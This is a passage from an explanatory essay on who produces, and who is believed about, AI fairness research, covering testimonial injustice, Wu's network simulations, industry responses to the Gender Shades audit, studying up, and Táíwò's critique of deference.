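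Newer counts show a similar pattern. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 publications on AI bias and found that 48.7% had a first author in the United States. The share was 58.3% for general fairness research, which supplies definitions and methods to people who work on particular uses such as medicine. The researchers searched mainly English-language databases, so they probably missed work published elsewhere, though they doubt that including it would reverse the pattern. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies try to develop AI responsibly. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. But *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports that institutions in the Global South contributed a larger share of papers in 2023 than in earlier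 years, when they contributed about 5%.

None of these counts shows that the published findings are wrong. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show that fairness methods work worse outside the countries that produce them. But they cite their own earlier research in Nepal, where language models showed forms of bias that tests developed elsewhere did not fully capture.

International teams might widen the range of questions researchers ask. *WEIRD FAccTs* found that papers by authors from several countries were less likely to study only Westerners. The difference was clearer at CHI, the conference on human–computer interaction, which had about eight times as many papers to compare. However, a team that already plans to study India has a reason to recruit an Indian co-author, so the choice of subject may explain who is on the team.

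### Who is believed

Even when people get to report a harm, others may not believe them. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses that term for cases where a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In her example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects Ripley of murdering her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses this as "female intuition". He wrongs Marge and misses the truth about his son. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, the most important kind of prejudice here is identity prejudice, which concerns the speaker's social group.

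A person can disbelieve someone who is right without committing testimonial injustice. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks up an acquaintance online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his opinion on a question in ethics. He is in fact an ethicist in a medical department. The philosopher is mistaken but not prejudiced, so this is not testimonial injustice, and Fricker would say the same if her mistake came from a careless search.

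Suppose a woman tells a company that the caption "a woman in a red costume" demeans her, and an engineer ignores the complaint. If he does so because he thinks women like her are oversensitive, he does her a testimonial injustice. If he ignores every complaint based on a single caption, he may be wrong about the caption without being prejudiced against her. Researchers can't tell which happened just from knowing that the company did nothing, but they could test for prejudice by sending companies identical complaints under different names, as they send employers matched job applications.

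Evidence from AI research itself is mostly personal. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) draw on 16 hours of recorded discussion among themselves to describe their experiences as early-career researchers in the United States. One class assignment required them to delete people with unusual medical records before building a model of insurance risk, and they recognised that they belonged to the groups being deleted. They also write that when they challenged harmful design decisions, the response cast doubt on whether they belonged in the field. The paper is good evidence of what they noticed and how it affected them, but it does not include their teachers' and colleagues' accounts, so readers cannot judge how much of the response was due to prejudice.

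Research on other professions suggests that such experiences are common. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, cites a study of US law professors by Meera Deo, who found that most of the women in her sample had been silenced, harassed or treated in similar ways. One had counted more than ten times when her colleagues ignored an idea until a man repeated it.

### A model in which the ignored group learns more

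In Wu's computer simulations, a group that others ignore can end up better informed than the people who ignore it. The simulated people, called agents, repeatedly choose between an option with a known success rate and one with an uncertain rate.

In an audit, the known option could be a word list that finds a real harm in half of all attempts. The uncertain option could be asking women who wear saris to sort the captions. Sorting finds a real harm in 60% of attempts, but the auditors know only that the rate is either 60% or 40%.

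Each auditor starts with a random degree of belief, p, that sorting is the better method. In each round, auditors with p above 0.5 try sorting, and the others use the word list. They all share their results. Auditors in the marginalised group take account of everybody's results, while those in the dominant group take account only of results from their own group. After a success with sorting, an auditor who accepts the result updates her belief with Bayes' rule:

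p(new) = 0.6p / [0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)]

If p was 0.7, it rises to 0.78. After a failure, 0.6 and 0.4 swap, and p falls from 0.7 to 0.61. Results from the word list don't change p, since everyone already knows how well the list works.

An auditor who starts out 70% confident that the sorting method is better, then sees it fail three times in a row, drops to 41% and stops using it. Even though sorting is better, three attempts will all fail 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If every auditor gives up this way, nobody produces the evidence that could change their minds.

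Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of many combinations of group size, success rate and number of attempts per round. The marginalised group reached the truth more often and faster than the dominant group, and used the better option more often along the way. Except on very easy problems, it also reached the truth more often than a community in which everyone listened to everyone. The dominant group and the two groups combined did worse than that community.

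The marginalised group does better than the dominant group partly because it has more evidence. It does better than the open community, where everyone hears every result, because a run of bad luck there can persuade everyone to abandon the better option at once. Dominant auditors who ignore some of the bad results may keep trying the sorting method for longer, and the marginalised auditors can learn from their later successes.

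In another version, the dominant group discounts the other group's results rather than ignoring them. With a discount of one half, a dominant auditor at 0.7 who hears of a marginalised auditor's success moves to 0.74 instead of 0.78. Both groups always reach the same conclusion eventually, but the marginalised group reaches the truth first. Wu also simulated communities where people's contacts were mostly within their own group. Even when marginalised agents had no more sources of information than dominant ones, they reached the truth more often, though usually more slowly.

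The two groups in Wu's model differ only in whose evidence they accept. The model therefore does not support the view, held by most standpoint theorists, that living with mistreatment teaches people to recognise it. In the model, everyone also faces the same problem and agrees on what counts as a success. Those assumptions may hold for finding captions that name the wrong garment, but not for deciding whether "costume" demeans anyone.

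The ignored group must also be able to see the dominant group's results. In a comment on Wu's *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, a shorter account of the model, Kevin Zollman points out that people shut out of education may never see the evidence others produce, and that the model does not apply to them. They might still have an advantage for some other reason. In auditing, the model would not fit researchers who cannot afford the journals and conferences where others report their results.

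Wu notes that a group gains the same advantage without being oppressed if it hears everyone's results but keeps its own secret, as industrial scientists often do. A company that reads every outside audit and publishes none of its internal tests would be in this position. The simulations show that such advantages are possible, but researchers would need to study real communities to learn how often they occur.

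### How companies answered *Gender Shades*

Companies did respond to *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of programs that classify faces by gender. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the programs of the three companies that the audit had named. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

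Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, about as many as the named companies' programs had in 2017. This suggests, but does not prove, that public criticism prompted the named companies' improvements. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's programs in 2017, so those might have improved since then too. The named companies could also have adjusted their programs to do well on these portraits, which a test with new faces would reveal.

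Amazon publicly disputed the results in early 2019. Matt Wood, a senior manager, objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which estimates traits such as gender, and not facial recognition, which matches a face to a person's identity. He also said they had not used the latest version of the software. The first objection correctly limits the finding, since a program can misjudge people's gender and still match their faces correctly, but it doesn't refute the gender errors. Anyone with access to the portraits and the new version could have tested the second objection.

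A group of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit that spring and called on Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. Amazon suspended police use in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the murder of George Floyd, so it is hard to say how much the audit contributed.

Amazon's stated objections concerned methods and did not mention the researchers' identities, so by themselves they are not evidence of testimonial injustice. Prejudice can, however, make people look harder for faults in a method. The other companies' responses do not rule out an effect of identity. Buolamwini and Gebru, both Black women, did the original audit while working at MIT and Microsoft, and those affiliations may have helped them get a hearing that an unknown researcher would not have had.

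### One finding, opposite demands

People can also accept a finding but use it for purposes its authors would reject. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people, most of them from the Chicago area, about bias in an algorithm that predicts where crime will occur. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers and five came from the public sector. No police department had adopted the algorithm.

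The model's developers had used it to study the police as well as crime. They found that when crime rose in wealthier neighbourhoods, arrests rose too. In poorer neighbourhoods, arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. They suspected that the police had limited resources and prioritised wealthier areas, and they recommended allocating patrols according to need.

Interviewees drew different conclusions from the evidence of bias. Some wanted to reform how police allocate patrols, some wanted to reject predictive policing altogether, and some wanted to collect data on people in authority. Others saw crime as a product of social conditions and wanted to repair families and communities. More powerful interviewees used the evidence to reaffirm their own authority or existing institutions. Those with personal experience of the criminal justice system traced the bias to the system as a whole.

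Different readings can be consistent with the same arrest figures. A person who thinks police protect residents may see neglect in the figures and ask for more patrols. Another who thinks police endanger residents may see a system that serves the rich, and would not want more policing. In Longino's terms, the two have different background assumptions, and more precise arrest data would not settle their disagreement.

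Ziosi and Pruss argue that people's readings reflected their social positions and political aims. Their study included only two police officers and two people who had been through the criminal justice system, so it cannot show how common each reading is in any group. Of the 62 people they tried to recruit, 29% took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing. Still, the study shows why an auditor should say what she thinks follows from a finding. If she reports only that a system is biased, the organisation that runs it will probably have the most say over the remedy.

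### Studying up

Most audits examine how algorithms treat people with little power. In her 1972 essay *Up the Anthropologist*, Laura Nader urged her fellow anthropologists to "study up" as well, by investigating the people and institutions that hold power. A researcher who studies only poor tenants, for example, may look for the causes of their problems in how they live and overlook the landlords and banks.

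Barabas and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Up*, applied Nader's idea to algorithmic fairness. US courts use software to predict whether defendants will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released before trial. Barabas and colleagues used the same technique to predict when judges will set bail that a defendant cannot afford. Their model also draws on court records, but it treats the judge rather than the defendant as the source of risk.

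An auditor who studied up in the sari case would ask who chose the model's training captions, whether anyone tested the model on Indian weddings, and who decided the results were good enough for release. The answers could show whether the word "costume" came from web pages, from a label set or from a decision to ignore a known fault. She could not learn this from a panel of brides. The audit of Google image search used photographs of executives to see how the system described powerful people, but it could not show how such people decide what the system does.

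Nader knew that powerful people are hard to study because they are busy and often don't want to be studied. Ziosi and Pruss had trouble recruiting public-sector interviewees because of concerns about confidentiality, and made up some of the shortfall by interviewing a contractor and a member of an oversight body. Access also affects the kind of evidence researchers can collect. Of the 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, 106 used interviews. Employees can explain decisions that outsiders would never have known about, but they may leave out whatever embarrasses them or their employer.

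Researchers inside companies can see more than outsiders, but their employers can stop them from publishing what they find. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, was co-leading an AI ethics team at Google. Managers asked her to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She left that December. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out the following year and is now the second most cited of the 692 publications that Shrestha and colleagues analysed. A less prominent employee might have withdrawn it without anyone outside the company knowing.

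Companies can also influence research without blocking it. People who work for a company, or hope to, have a reason to choose questions it will tolerate, and a count of papers doesn't include audits that nobody proposed. Among the leading institutions in general fairness research, Google had the largest share of authors (18.6%), though a much smaller share of first authors (9.6%). These figures do not show that Google steered the research.

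### Speaking for a group

People often respond to these inequalities by letting members of marginalised groups decide what a finding means. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) describes how activists and academics encourage privileged people to "pass the mic" on the grounds that disadvantage gives others special political insight. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò agrees that social position affects knowledge but objects to making deference a general rule.

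Táíwò's *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* begins with a journalist who offered to give him a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. She was imagining people from poor, segregated neighbourhoods. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor and the son of skilled immigrants to the United States, and he did not grow up in such a neighbourhood. He argues that the advantages that bring people like him into influential "rooms", such as newsrooms and conferences, also make them unlike most of the people others expect them to represent.

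Suppose that 10% of women who married in saris have a postgraduate degree, and that 30% of these women find the word "costume" demeaning, compared with 60% of the rest. Overall, 57% of the women would find it demeaning (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 60%). But if a research team recruited one co-author at random from the women with postgraduate degrees, there would be a 70% chance that she did not find it demeaning. With other numbers, she might be more critical than most, and the team cannot tell from her identity alone whether her view is typical.

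Defenders of representation can reply that the choice is often between an unusual member of the group and no member at all. Táíwò grants much of this, writing that deference is often an improvement on what came before and that the person others defer to may well know more than anyone else present.

Defenders can also argue that someone can know a lot about a group without being typical of it. Toole compares the advantage of a marginalised standpoint to expertise, and a good doctor need not resemble the average patient. On this view, a disabled researcher may be better placed than her colleagues to judge what still needs doing for disabled people, even if her education and income are unusual. This is a good reason to ask her what the team has missed.

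When colleagues ask an author to validate captions on behalf of women who wear saris, she can point out errors and explain why the word "costume" does or doesn't bother her. But a claim about sari wearers in general needs a panel of them.

Deference can also harm the person who receives it. Fricker describes a family doctor whose patients ask him questions that only a specialist could answer well. Their excessive trust burdens him because he knows that his best advice may mislead them. In another of her examples, a professor asks a junior colleague to criticise her work, but he admires her too much to criticise it usefully. An author whose colleagues accept her every judgement about saris has both problems, because she has to answer questions beyond her knowledge and nobody corrects her mistakes.

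Deferring to her also lets her colleagues avoid responsibility. Táíwò warns that deference gives people an excuse to leave difficult judgements to others. If critics attack the paper's reading of "costume", the professor can say that he relied on his co-author. The team could prevent this by publishing her reasons, stating that they come from one reader, and having every author defend the conclusion. She should also be free to refuse the task without anyone taking her silence as approval.

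Táíwò would prefer to change who is in the room, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The emergency manager who led the city's switch to a new water source was African-American, but this did not protect the city's many African-American residents. Within a month of the switch, residents reported that their water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environment department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that kept the reported lead levels within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples.

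The residents found scientists with laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits, and showed that the official report was false, rather than asking anyone to defer to them. Women who wear saris could work with auditors in a similar way, choosing the photographs and questions while the auditors run the tests and publish the data. A laboratory cannot test for an insult as it can for lead, but the women could at least disagree about "costume" in their own names, and no single co-author would have to speak for them all.
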